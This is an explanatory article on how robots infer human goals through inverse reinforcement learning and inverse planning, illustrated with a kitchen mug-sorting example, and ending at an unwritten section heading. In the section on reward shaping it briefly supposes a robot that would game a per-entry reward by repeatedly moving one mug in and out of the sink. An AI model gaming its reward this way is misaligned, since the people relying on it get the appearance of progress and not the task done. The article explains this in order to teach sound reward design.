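# How robots infer human goals that their own concepts cannot express

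## What are a goal, a reward function and a robot's ontology?

Goal inference means working out, from what a person does or says, what they are trying to achieve. Roboticists and cognitive scientists both study it. A robot that helps people needs it because people rarely spell out what they want, even when they speak. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who asks a robot for oatmeal without saying whether to use milk or water, which toppings to prepare or what order to do the steps in.

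Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse planning are two long-standing approaches to inferring human goals. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function, which assigns numerical scores to situations, by assuming that the person acts roughly to get a high score. Inverse planning compares candidate goals by how sensible the person's actions would be as a plan for reaching each one. With both approaches, the robot can infer only goals that it can describe. Its *ontology* is the set of terms it can use to describe the world.

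Suppose a kitchen has a sink, a shelf, an open laptop and several mugs on the counter, some dirty and some clean. A person moves the mugs one at a time while a robot with a camera and an arm watches. She wants the dirty mugs in the sink and every mug kept away from the laptop. She has told the robot neither of these things, and later it will have to do the job itself.

### States, actions and rewards

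A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where each mug stands, which mugs are dirty and where the laptop is. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state, such as picking up a mug. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to get a high total.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) combines these into a model of a task, with states, actions, a causal model of how each action changes the state, and rewards or costs. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a head chef. The state covers the kitchen staff and the available ingredients, burners, ovens and counter space. The actions include delegating tasks and allotting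 equipment to dishes, and the causal model has to account for uncertain preparation times.

An MDP can represent a goal by giving the agent a small penalty for each step until it reaches the goal. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used for their experiments, every move carried such a penalty, so the best policy was to take the shortest path. In the kitchen version, the person receives a small penalty for each step until no dirty mug remains outside the sink.

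Her wish about the laptop concerns the whole route, and a reward function can handle it through a *feature*, a measured quantity of a state. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, worked with a robot arm that carried a cup over a laptop until a person pushed it away. Their features included the height of the robot's hand above the table, whether the cup was upright, and how close the hand was to the laptop, measured horizontally out to 0.3 metres so that passing over the laptop at any height would count. A simple reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

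r(s) = w₁ × (dirty mugs in the sink) + w₂ × (closeness of the carried mug to the laptop)

If closeness is 1 directly above the laptop and falls to 0 at 0.3 metres, then a positive w₁ and a negative w₂ describe what the person wants fairly well. With a reward function like this, learning from her behaviour means estimating the weights of two features that somebody chose beforehand.

### Goals, predicates and grounding

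One can also write the person's goal as a statement. Beßler, Porzel and colleagues, in *Foundations of the Socio-physical Model of Activities (SOMA) for Autonomous Robotic Agents*, define a goal as "a description of a desired situation", which the agent achieves only if the situation at the end satisfies the description. For the mugs, such a description might be:

for every x: if mug(x) and dirty(x), then in(x, sink)

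Here dirty(x) and in(x, sink) are *predicates*, which are properties or relations that are either true or false. The statement is a *semantic goal representation* because its meaning follows from the meanings of its parts. Changing "sink" to "dishwasher" therefore gives a new goal without altering the rest of the statement. The laptop wish can be written in the same form with a predicate near(x, laptop) that has to stay false throughout, but someone then has to decide how many centimetres count as near.

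In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat this ability to combine as a central property of goals. A runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon and also avoid injury has a joint goal, which changes how she trains. Combining behaviours instead of goals does not work in general. For example, suppose a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one on one occasion, and the big cheese and a small pink one on another. Averaging the two best routes may take the rat straight to the big cheese and past both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals before planning its route. Abel and Ho count reward functions among several goal languages, including logic and programs, and review proofs that the usual kind of reward function cannot express every preference over behaviour.

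A predicate is a symbol, and its *grounding* is whatever connects it to the robot's camera. The grounding for dirty(x) could be an image classifier that takes a picture of a mug and returns true or false. If the classifier mistakes a shadow for a coffee stain, the robot has the predicate but grounds it badly. A robot with no predicate for dirt has a different problem, which better classifiers for its existing predicates will not fix.

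### What robot ontologies contain

In practice a robot's ontology can be anything from a large formal knowledge base to three or four lines of code.

SOMA, the household-robot ontology that Beßler and colleagues built, is a large example. Version 1.1.0 has 416 classes, 203 relations between objects and 1,330 logical axioms. It defines a cup as a container designed to hold liquids. A reasoning program can use definitions like this to work out which objects in a kitchen could hold water and which provably could not. SOMA also separates what an object is from the role it plays at a given time, so a hammer can serve as a door stopper without being classified as a kind of door stopper.

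Planning programs can use a simpler ontology. *PDDL*, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard notation for planning problems, and *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses it for goal recognition. A planning domain in PDDL consists of a set of predicates and a set of operators, which are actions that turn one state into another. The mug example would need little more than the predicates mug, dirty, in, on and holding, and operators for picking up and putting down.

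*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviews over 100 papers on how robots represent tasks and sorts the representations into four kinds. Graphs contain entities such as "mug" and "table" and relations such as "on top of". Feature sets are lists like the one for the cup and the laptop. Feature embeddings are short vectors of numbers that a neural network computes, and the individual numbers may not match anything a person would recognise. The fourth kind is the robot's raw observations. Graphs and feature sets are readable, but people have to build them and will leave things out. According to the survey, nobody can write a feature set in advance that covers everything a person may care about. Raw observations include everything the sensors picked up, but a robot may need an impractical amount of human data to learn a reliable reward from them.

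A robot can lack a concept even when its sensors supply all the data needed to compute it. The unprocessed state in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* had 27 dimensions, including the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects in the scene. The distance from the cup to the laptop could be computed from these data, but a reward function that weights only height and uprightness has no term for it. Whether a robot "has" a concept therefore depends on the terms in which it can express goals and rewards, not just on what its sensors measure.

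Sensors may shape what concepts a robot forms. In *Ontological challenges to Cohabitation with Self-taught Robots*, Borgo distinguishes a top-level ontology, which depends mainly on what an agent can sense and do, from an agent-level ontology, which develops from its history of interacting with the world. A robot with detectors for chlorides and nitrates might sort its surroundings by chemistry and ignore shape. Borgo calls the argument speculative, and it concerns robots that learn without human help. With a kitchen robot, the usual problem is that the people who wrote its concepts left some out.

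### Inferring a goal from actions

Given a set of candidate goals, the robot can weigh them with Bayes' rule:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(actions | g) × P(g)

The left side is the *posterior*, the probability of goal g after the robot has seen the actions. P(g) is the *prior*, the probability of g beforehand, and P(actions | g) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person with goal g would have acted this way. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every candidate goal and then scales the results to sum to 1.

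Different systems use different priors. In their cooking experiments, Ghose and colleagues start with every dish equally likely. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) makes a goal's prior inversely proportional to the effort needed to reach it, so nearby objects start out more likely. The prior also determines which goals a system considers at all, and this set of goals is called the *hypothesis space*.

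For the likelihood, the robot needs a model of how people act. The standard choice is the *noisily rational* model, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a, g))

Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a in state s for someone who has goal g. In the simplest case, it is the negative of the total cost of reaching the goal through that action. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks good actions. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) explains that an agent with β = 0 acts at random, and one with infinite β always takes the best action.

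Suppose a person has picked up a dirty mug and stands four steps from the sink and four from the shelf, in opposite directions. The robot considers two possible goals, "dirty mugs in the sink" and "all mugs on the shelf", and gives each a probability of 0.5. We count only the steps needed for the mug in her hand. If her goal is the sink, a step towards it puts her on a four-step route, while a step the other way makes the route six steps. With β = 1, the model gives the step towards the sink a probability of about 0.88 under the sink goal and 0.12 under the shelf goal. When she takes that step, the posterior for the sink goal rises from 0.5 to 0.88. A second step in the same direction raises it to 0.98. If the robot had used β = 0.5, the first step would have raised it only to 0.73, and with β = 0 it would have stayed at 0.5 however far she walked.

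Those two steps don't distinguish "dirty mugs in the sink" from "all mugs in the sink", since carrying a dirty mug to the sink serves both goals equally well. The robot learns more once the last dirty mug is in the sink, when it can see whether the person goes back for a clean one. Cooking goals often overlap in the same way. For example, a cook who sends someone for two raw eggs may be making a frittata or a soufflé. Ghose and colleagues call a state in which different goals require different next actions a *critical decision point*, and their robot chooses its own moves partly to bring the person to one.

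There is some evidence that people interpret each other's behaviour in much this way. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, and asked them at various points which goal it was heading for. A model of this kind, which also allowed the dot's goal to change, predicted their ratings very accurately. In one comparison, the dot took the same path around a wall that was either solid or had a gap in it. When there was a gap, people thought one of the goals was much less likely, presumably because a dot heading for that goal would have gone through. What an action reveals depends on what else the agent could have done. However, the mazes were tiny and the goals were labelled, so the experiment provides little evidence about where candidate goals come from.

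The model also does not fully explain how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to rival models of noisy choice and argues that human motivation does not reduce to preferences or utility functions, because people act for reasons. As Baker and colleagues observe, a low β fits almost any sequence of actions moderately well. A robot that assumes a low β can therefore mistake deliberate actions for careless ones.

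### Listed, expressible and inexpressible goals

The person's goal may be on the robot's list of candidate goals. It may be missing from the list even though the robot has the concepts to express it. Or expressing it may require a concept the robot doesn't have.

A robot might have three candidate goals on its list: "dirty mugs in the sink", "all mugs on the shelf" and "all mugs on the table". If the person wants the dirty mugs in the sink, the robot can infer this with Bayes' rule because the goal is on its list. Much of the literature assumes that the person's goal is on the list. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that Bayesian methods typically consider a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues, which prepares up to 30 different meals with a person, receives its candidate goals in advance.

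Now suppose the person wants the dirty mugs in the sink *and* the clean ones on the shelf. That goal is not on the list, so its prior is zero. Since the rule multiplies by the prior, the goal's probability stays at zero however long the robot watches. This is called *misspecification*, which means that the true goal lies outside the hypothesis space. The robot still has every concept it needs to express the goal: mug, dirty, in, on, sink and shelf, plus "clean" as "not dirty". But it lacks a way to find the right combination among very many. Even six mugs and four places to put them allow 4,096 final arrangements.

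*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with a game in which an observer guesses the word that someone is spelling out of lettered blocks. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. The model proposes words that would complete the towers built so far, and a particle filter, which keeps a small weighted sample of guesses, drops those that fit the actions badly. The model can add new words to its list, but only by combining the same fixed set of letters. Kitchen goals can be just as open. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that works out a dinner from a remark such as "I want a quick Italian dinner", the cook's actions and a question about the sauce. Such *open-ended goal inference* does without a fixed list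 of goals, and may or may not involve new concepts.

Without a predicate for dirt, the robot can't find the right goal by searching longer. Suppose it sees the second and fifth mugs go into the sink. It can form the goal "mug 2 and mug 5 in the sink", which fits what happened this evening but will be wrong tomorrow, when other mugs are dirty. No description it can build from "mug", "in", "on", "sink" and "shelf" picks out the right mugs on both days.

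The same problem can arise in a reward function that leaves out the laptop. If the only features are height above the table and uprightness, an upright mug directly over the laptop scores the same as an upright mug at the same height a metre away, whatever the weights. The robot therefore cannot learn from the person's detour around the laptop by adjusting the weights. It needs *ontology extension*, which means adding a feature, object type or predicate that it could not have defined from those it already had. The robot does not need ontology extension for a goal already on its list or for a new combination of existing concepts.

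Whether a robot can already express a goal depends on what it can do with its terms as well as on which terms it has. A robot that can do arithmetic on coordinates when it states a goal can define "within 0.3 metres of the laptop", so the laptop wish is merely unlisted. A robot that has the same camera but can only weight two fixed features has to acquire the distance as a new feature. Dirt may be harder for both robots, because no predicate learned from the camera's pictures can detect a stain at the bottom of the mug if the camera can't see it.

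## When does inferring a goal's meaning give a different answer from estimating a reward?

Suppose the kitchen robot has every concept it needs, including dirt and distance from the laptop. Its designers could have it watch the person and estimate the weights of a reward function, or have it look for a statement such as "every dirty mug is in the sink". The two approaches often lead to the same behaviour. The behaviour differs when one learner has terms that the other lacks, when the learners start out favouring different explanations, or when the goal concerns the order of events and only one learner can represent order.

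### How IRL estimates a reward

*Generalized Inverse Planning* (Xie, Gao and Zhu, 2020) describes the standard procedure for IRL, which Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004. The robot guesses a weight for each of its features, finds the best policy for those weights, and adds up each feature along the paths the policy produces. It then compares these totals with those from the person's paths and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. If the robot would carry mugs over the laptop more often than the person does, it lowers the weight on closeness to the laptop. It repeats these steps until the totals match.

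Many different weights can give matching totals. Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, deals with this by choosing the most random distribution over paths that still matches the person's totals. When actions have predictable effects, this gives

P(path) ∝ exp(w · f(path))

where f(path) lists the feature totals along the path and w lists the weights. It is the noisily rational model again, applied to whole paths instead of single actions.

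### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal, including the one the person followed. Ng and Russell pointed this out when they proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 2000.

The noisily rational model gets rid of the zero reward, because someone with nothing to gain would act at random, and a person who carries ten dirty mugs straight to the sink evidently doesn't. Other ambiguities survive. Doubling every reward and halving β gives exactly the same predictions, for example. So does *potential-based shaping*, which adds a bonus for moving to a better state and takes it back for moving to a worse one:

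R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state and s′ is the next state. The *potential* Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

Let Φ be 1 when a certain mug is in the sink and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Shaping adds 0.9 to the reward when the person puts the mug in the sink. If she takes it out on the next step, shaping subtracts 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the total is zero. If she leaves it there, shaping subtracts 0.1 on every later step, and those amounts, discounted, also add up to 0.9, so the total is again zero. Shaping changes the value of her policy by the same amount whatever she does with the mug, so the best policy stays the best. It also lowers the value of every action in a given state equally. The noisily rational model depends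 only on differences between action values, so even a robot that knew the exact probability of each action she might take could not tell R from R′.

The form of the bonus matters, because a robot that earned a point each time a mug entered the sink, and lost nothing when one came out, would do best by repeatedly moving a single mug in and out. Abel and Ho illustrate the same mistake with a marathon runner whose goal is to beat yesterday's time. Unless she also minds getting slower, her best plan is to keep slowing down and then improving.

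Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data. They worked out which ones for several sources of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of paths. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a data source as a function from rewards to data. If two rewards would produce the same data, no learner can tell them apart from that source. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) applies the same approach to people who do not discount the future at a constant rate.

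The ambiguity is often harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* notes that if a robot only needs a best policy, it can use any reward that has the same best policies as the true one. In the kitchen where the robot learned, R′ will do as well as R. But two rewards with the same best policies in one kitchen can have different best policies in another.

It can also be unclear what the person believes. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. A robot can't tell which from the action alone, but if it already knows he hates anchovies, it has good reason to suspect a mistake.

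### A third dirty mug

Now let the person put two dirty mugs, A and B, in the sink. One learner estimates a reward with a separate feature for each mug:

r(s) = w_A × (A in sink) + w_B × (B in sink)

One learner concludes that both weights are positive. Another learner considers statements about mugs in general and concludes that every dirty mug should be in the sink. The next day there is a new dirty mug, C.

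The reward learner has no term for C, so its reward is the same wherever C stands. It leaves C in place unless C is in the way. It puts A in the sink even if A is clean this time. The learner with the general statement puts C in the sink and leaves A alone if A is clean.

The apparent advantage of inferring goals over estimating rewards does not come from logic alone, because "A in the sink and B in the sink" is also a logical statement. As long as A and B are the only dirty mugs, this list and the general rule call for the same actions, so their likelihoods are equal and watching cannot change the odds between them. If the robot starts out considering the list three times as probable as the rule, that ratio will be the same after it sees those two mugs go into the sink a hundred times. What the robot does with C therefore depends on its prior. A prior that favours short descriptions will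 usually favour the rule once there are many mugs, because the list needs a clause for each mug while the rule stays the same length. The same prior can also favour a rule that is too broad, such as "every mug in the sink", which is shorter still.

A reward learner can also get C right if it has a better feature. Let n(s) be the number of dirty mugs outside the sink, and let the reward be −n(s). This reward favors putting C in the sink, is unaffected by clean mugs, and works for any number of mugs. The learner only has to learn that the weight on n(s) is negative. The result depends on whether the learner's terms cover mugs in general, what prior probability it assigns to each description, and whether it can build new descriptions from old terms. Whether the representation is called a "goal" or a "reward" makes no difference here.

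An experiment by Xie and colleagues supports this. In their imagined scenario, a newcomer to a tribe watches the chief perform a three-stage ritual. The chief takes all five torches from the first stage, one or three bamboos from the second, and four pieces of clay from the third. The researchers gave the demonstrations to two learners, maximum entropy IRL and their own proposed method. Both could build concepts from the same language, which has terms for "all", "some" and "the number of". When the researchers raised the supply to six of each object, both learners still took the right things. Given general concepts, IRL could handle new objects, although it failed at a separate problem, reproducing the order of the stages.

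### Rewards made from templates

Some language systems make it hard to say whether they infer a goal or a reward. Karamcheti, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*, built one for a simulated robot that moves blocks between coloured rooms. Given the command "Put the block in the green room", a neural network picks the template blockInRoom and the argument roomIsGreen. A lookup table replaces the argument with the actual room, which gives

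blockInRoom block0 room1

Karamcheti and colleagues also use this predicate as the reward function and give it to a planner. They call the unfilled template a *lifted* reward function, meaning it does not yet refer to particular objects.

An earlier system by Arumugam and colleagues also turned commands into reward functions, but it treated every combination of template and argument as a separate answer. If trained only on "agent in red room" and "block in green room", it could not produce "block in red room". The DRAGGN network chooses the template and the argument separately, so it can produce pairs that never appeared together in training. Since both systems output rewards, this gain comes entirely from composition. The designers still supplied every template and argument beforehand, which fixed the full set of possible tasks.

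Karamcheti and colleagues used rewards for some commands, but for a command like "go three steps south, then two steps west", they had the network output the actions directly. A separate reward function for every exact sequence of steps would soon become unmanageable.

Abel and Ho cite work by Tasse and colleagues, who showed that under a few assumptions ordinary reward functions can be combined using "and", "or" and "not", following the rules of logic.

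### Why the person wants it

De Font-Reaulx makes a different objection, that reward functions leave out why somebody values an outcome. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine, and an IRL system may conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding for her. The system then cannot infer that she would like to avoid the flu by other means, because nothing in its reward function connects the vaccine to the illness.

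He proposes calculating an outcome's value as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, not having it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected value is −5 with the vaccine and −20 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 15 to her even if she gets nothing else out of it. If she were already immune, vaccination would be worth 0.

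This kind of reasoning also applies to preferences that a person has never had to act on. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never seen the man near one. He infers this from the fact that almost everyone values health and safety.

De Font-Reaulx's criticism applies to logical goals as much as to rewards. The goal "every dirty mug is in the sink" leaves out the person's wish for clean mugs at breakfast, and a robot that inferred this goal would ignore an empty dishwasher. A reward for clean mugs at breakfast, together with a model of what sinks and dishwashers do, would handle both the sink and the dishwasher. He thinks reinforcement learning already has the basic tools for this in its models of how the world works. As with mug C, much depends on which outcomes the learner has terms for.

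### Reward as form, preference as meaning

Abel and Ho use a distinction from linguistics to explain how goals relate to rewards. *Syntax* is the form of an expression, and *semantics* is its meaning. "Rex chased the neighbour's cat" and "The neighbour's cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. On their account, a reward function is also a form. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences over policies that the whole reward function produces, once someone has decided how to add up rewards over time.

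On this view, some of the ambiguity in IRL is between rewards that mean the same thing. R and its shaped version R′ express the same preferences, so a robot loses nothing whichever it infers. But the reward with separate terms for A and B differs in meaning from −n(s). The two lead to the same actions when A and B are the only dirty mugs, but they can lead to different ones when there is a third.

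Synonymous goals can still differ in how easy they are to use. Abel and Ho compare two nearly equivalent goals, "eat out less" and "cook at home more". The second is easier to plan with because a person can start by thinking of a dish instead of going through all the restaurants to avoid.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks can be expressed in the language of *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the most recent step. They defined a task as a *set of acceptable policies*. A reward captures the task if all the acceptable policies are equally good from the starting state and every other policy is worse. They proved that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward captures the task.

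For example, a robot carrying a tray through a kitchen has to pass a table and then a trolley, each on the left or the right. The person wants it to keep to one side the whole way so that she can stay clear of it, but she doesn't care which side. Only left-left and right-right are acceptable. The state records only which obstacle comes next.

Call the rewards for passing the table on the left and right a and b, and those for passing the trolley on the left and right c and d. Three things have to hold:

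- Left-left is better than right-left, so a > b.
- Left-left is better than left-right, so c > d.
- Left-left and right-right are equally good, so a + c = b + d.

The first two conditions make a + c greater than b + d, which contradicts the third. Discounting doesn't remove the contradiction, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives the abstract version of this case, with two states and two actions.

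*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states exactly which sets of policies a reward can single out as optimal. Each state must have a menu of good actions, and the set must consist of all policies that always choose from these menus. In the tray example, left and right both have to be on the menu at the table and at the trolley, so the set also has to include left-right. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, because the three moves would have to be equally good, and always playing rock would then be optimal too.

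If the state also recorded which side of the table the robot had passed, a reward of 1 for passing the trolley on the same side would solve the tray problem. The theorem is therefore about reward functions for a given description of the world. Adding memory to the state can greatly increase the number of states, because possible histories multiply very quickly as they get longer. This is one reason Abel and colleagues give for focusing on Markov rewards.

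The failure also doesn't occur in every environment. Abel and Ho informally state the theorem as a claim that every finite environment contains a set of policies that no reward can express. This is stronger than the 2021 result, and it is false for an environment with a single state, where the designer can simply reward the acceptable actions. Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that efficiently construct a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does. They also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. If the person objected only to right-right, a slightly higher reward for left at each obstacle would meet this standard, although it could not make the other three policies equally good. If the person wants the robot to keep to one side, no reward meets either standard.

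### When a Markov reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, looked for the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can represent someone's goals. They start from preferences between possible histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles that yield one history or another. They proved that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of these are standard in decision theory and go back to von Neumann and Morgenstern:

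- *Completeness*: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: her preferences do not go round in circles.
- *Independence*: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

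With these four alone, a reward always exists, but it may have to depend on the entire history. One can define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step improves the history so far, which requires a complete memory.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, to remove the need for memory. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same experience t in front of both. The axiom requires that t leaves the direction of the preference between A and B alone and only multiplies its strength by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The value of a history then follows a simple rule:

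u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The tray example breaks this axiom. The person prefers the robot to pass the trolley on the same side as it passed the table, so her preference about the trolley reverses if the robot passes the table on the other side. No factor between 0 and 1 can produce that reversal.

Most of what the person with the mugs wants fits easily with the axioms, including the wish about the laptop, since a mug above the laptop is equally bad whatever happened earlier. The standard axioms can be challenged on other grounds. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on completeness. Someone may be unable to rank justice against mercy and still not find them equally good. Bowling and colleagues also connect independence to objectives that give special weight to risk, which a person might reasonably have.

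### Logic, temporal logic and programs

Abel and Ho compare Markov reward with several other languages for goals, judging each by what it can express and what it makes easy to compute. The kitchen examples in this table are illustrations.

| Goal language | A kitchen goal | What it can express | What it makes easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | −1 for each dirty mug outside the sink at each step | Preferences that depend on the present step | Dynamic programming |
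| First-order logic | Every dirty mug is in the sink | About the same as Markov reward | Dynamic programming; combining statements |
| Temporal logic | No mug goes on the shelf until it has been washed | More than Markov reward, including order in time | Dynamic programming; combining statements |
| Reward-producing programs | A point for each dirty mug in the sink, double if the counter was cleared first | More than Markov reward, including order in time and composition | Varies with the program |

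Dynamic programming means working out how good a state is from how good the next states are, which saves the planner from examining every possible future separately.

A goal in first-order logic, as in PDDL, is usually a condition on the final state. A reward of 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise captures the same goal. But a true-or-false condition is poorly suited to expressing trade-offs. For example, "keep every mug away from the laptop" doesn't specify what to do when the only other route is very long, whereas a negative reward weight on closeness to the laptop determines how long a detour is worth making.

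Temporal logic adds words such as "until" and "always", so it can state the tray goal directly as "always left, or always right". Davidson and others (2025) treat goals as programs that produce rewards. According to Abel and Ho, this still treats a goal as something to score well on but gives the scoring more structure. A program can keep a record of earlier events and use it in the score, so it is both a reward function and a structured statement. This flexibility gives the learner far more candidate programs to consider, so it relies more on its prior.

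### A utility that carries over to new environments

Xie and colleagues argue that Markov rewards often fail to carry over from one environment to another, even when the task stays the same. In an example they take from Littman and others (2017), an agent should reach a goal state without visiting a bad state on the way. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount of 0.8, the designer has to choose a reward for the bad state that makes the agent behave as desired. The cut-off for this reward depends on p, the probability of a particular accident, while the instruction "don't visit the bad state until you reach the goal" is the same whatever p is. Xie and colleagues calculate that the size of the cut-off is 0.16 when p is 0.1 and 0.48 when p is 0.3.

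Their alternative, *maximum entropy inverse planning*, learns from the order of states in the demonstrations. It looks for a function that tends to give later states higher scores than earlier ones. Each pair of states counts +1 if the later state has the higher score, −1 if it has the lower, and 0 if they tie. The average over all pairs, known as Kendall's τ, measures the fit. The reward for entering a state then depends on how its score compares with the scores of all the states before it.

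The method builds its scores from concepts, which it constructs from simpler predicates. It starts with concepts that use few predicates, adds whichever concept best separates the demonstrations from its own simulated plans, and moves on to more complex concepts when the simple ones stop helping. This finds new combinations of existing terms but does not extend the ontology, because the objects, relations and effects of actions are given in advance.

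In the example with the bad state, inverse planning and maximum entropy IRL both learned from demonstrations with p = 0.1 and behaved perfectly at that value. When Xie and colleagues raised p to 0.3, only inverse planning still did the right thing. But the two methods performed about equally when p was below 0.24, and neither learned anything useful when it was above 0.85.

The ritual produced a similar contrast. During the demonstrations, the newcomer could reach the stages only in the right order, but Xie and colleagues then let the learners enter them in any order. The inverse planning learner followed the chief's order almost perfectly, with a τ of 0.96, while the IRL learner did not learn it.

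The IRL learner had little chance of learning the order, since it compares totals and the totals are the same whatever the order. A version with a feature such as "torches taken before any bamboo" might have done better. Both tests are tiny, and Xie and colleagues designed them to highlight this difference. Their largest experiment used 15 human demonstrations of folding clothes in a simulator, and the learned utility worked on clothes with different outlines. For that task they show examples of successful folds but no comparison with IRL.

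### Inverse planning against Bayesian IRL in 2020

In the ritual, the two learners shared the same concepts, but only one could represent order. An older experiment compared two methods that considered the same possible goals but used different models of the person. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested an inverse planner called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) against Bayesian IRL. SIPS assumes that people plan only a little way ahead, carry out that part of the plan and then plan again. It tracks a sample of possible goals and partial plans as it observes actions. The Bayesian IRL baseline assumes that people know the value of every action and sometimes choose a worse one by accident.

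The tests used four domains. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger to one of three places. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent in a maze uses keys to reach one of three gems, and each key works only once. In Block Words, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, the agent carries out one of 20 sets of attacks on computer servers. The number of possible states ranges from 125 in Taxi to about 10³⁰ in Intrusion Detection.

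Bayesian IRL needs the value of every action for every goal. Value iteration, the usual way to compute these values, visits the states repeatedly, and most of the domains had too many states for that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore ran two versions. One sampled states at random, up to 250,000 times. The other, which they called an oracle, was given in advance the states that would appear in the test and computed values for those. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after half and after three-quarters of the actions.

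| Domain | SIPS | Bayesian IRL, random states | Bayesian IRL, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 56%, 67% | 42%, 92% | 44%, 86% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 60%, 80% |
| Block Words | 84%, 91% | 49%, 56% | 80%, 96% |
| Intrusion Detection | 87%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 100%, 100% |

SIPS was also much faster than the random version in the three larger domains. In Doors, Keys & Gems, it averaged 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 for the random version. In Taxi it was slower, at 2.55 seconds compared with 0.16.

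The baselines had a fair representation of the goals. They received the same list as SIPS, with a reward of 1 for reaching each goal, and the same uniform prior. In other respects the comparison favoured SIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the non-optimal test actions with the same model of planning that SIPS assumes. The random version of IRL did no better than guessing, scoring 33% with three goals and 5% with twenty, because value iteration had not finished. Those scores reflect the computation needed to solve large planning problems exactly, so they don't measure how well rewards represent goals. The oracle version of IRL, which knew the test states in advance as no real robot could, beat SIPS in all four domains by the three-quarter mark. The running times come from different programming languages on different computers, but the counts of visited states also favour SIPS, with about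 2,100 in the maze with the gems against 250,000 for IRL.

An older symbolic method, which scores each goal by how much longer the agent's route is than the shortest route to that goal, also did well. When the agents acted optimally, it ranked the true goal first every time by the three-quarter mark in all four domains, although it took up to 30 times as long as SIPS.

The methods differed most when the agent made a mistake. In one maze, the agent wanted the blue gem but used its only key on the first of two doors and got stuck. SIPS inferred the blue gem, since an agent that plans only a few steps ahead might well use the key too early. The oracle version of IRL settled on the red gem. After the mistake, the agent could not reach any gem, so its later actions gave IRL no further evidence about which one it wanted. In another maze, the agent turned back for a key it had passed. IRL treated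 the return as a possible random slip and kept favouring the wrong gem.

In a pilot study, eight people judged ten paths through such mazes, including six on which the agent took a poor route or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the oracle IRL. On mazes that five human players had attempted, SIPS picked the right gem 79% of the time by the three-quarter mark. The samples are small and the baseline is a form of IRL from 2007, so the figures are a poor guide to how later reward-learning systems would compare. But all the methods had the same goals to choose from, so their different answers about the stuck agent came from their different assumptions about how it plans.

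## What if the person plans with different concepts from the robot's?

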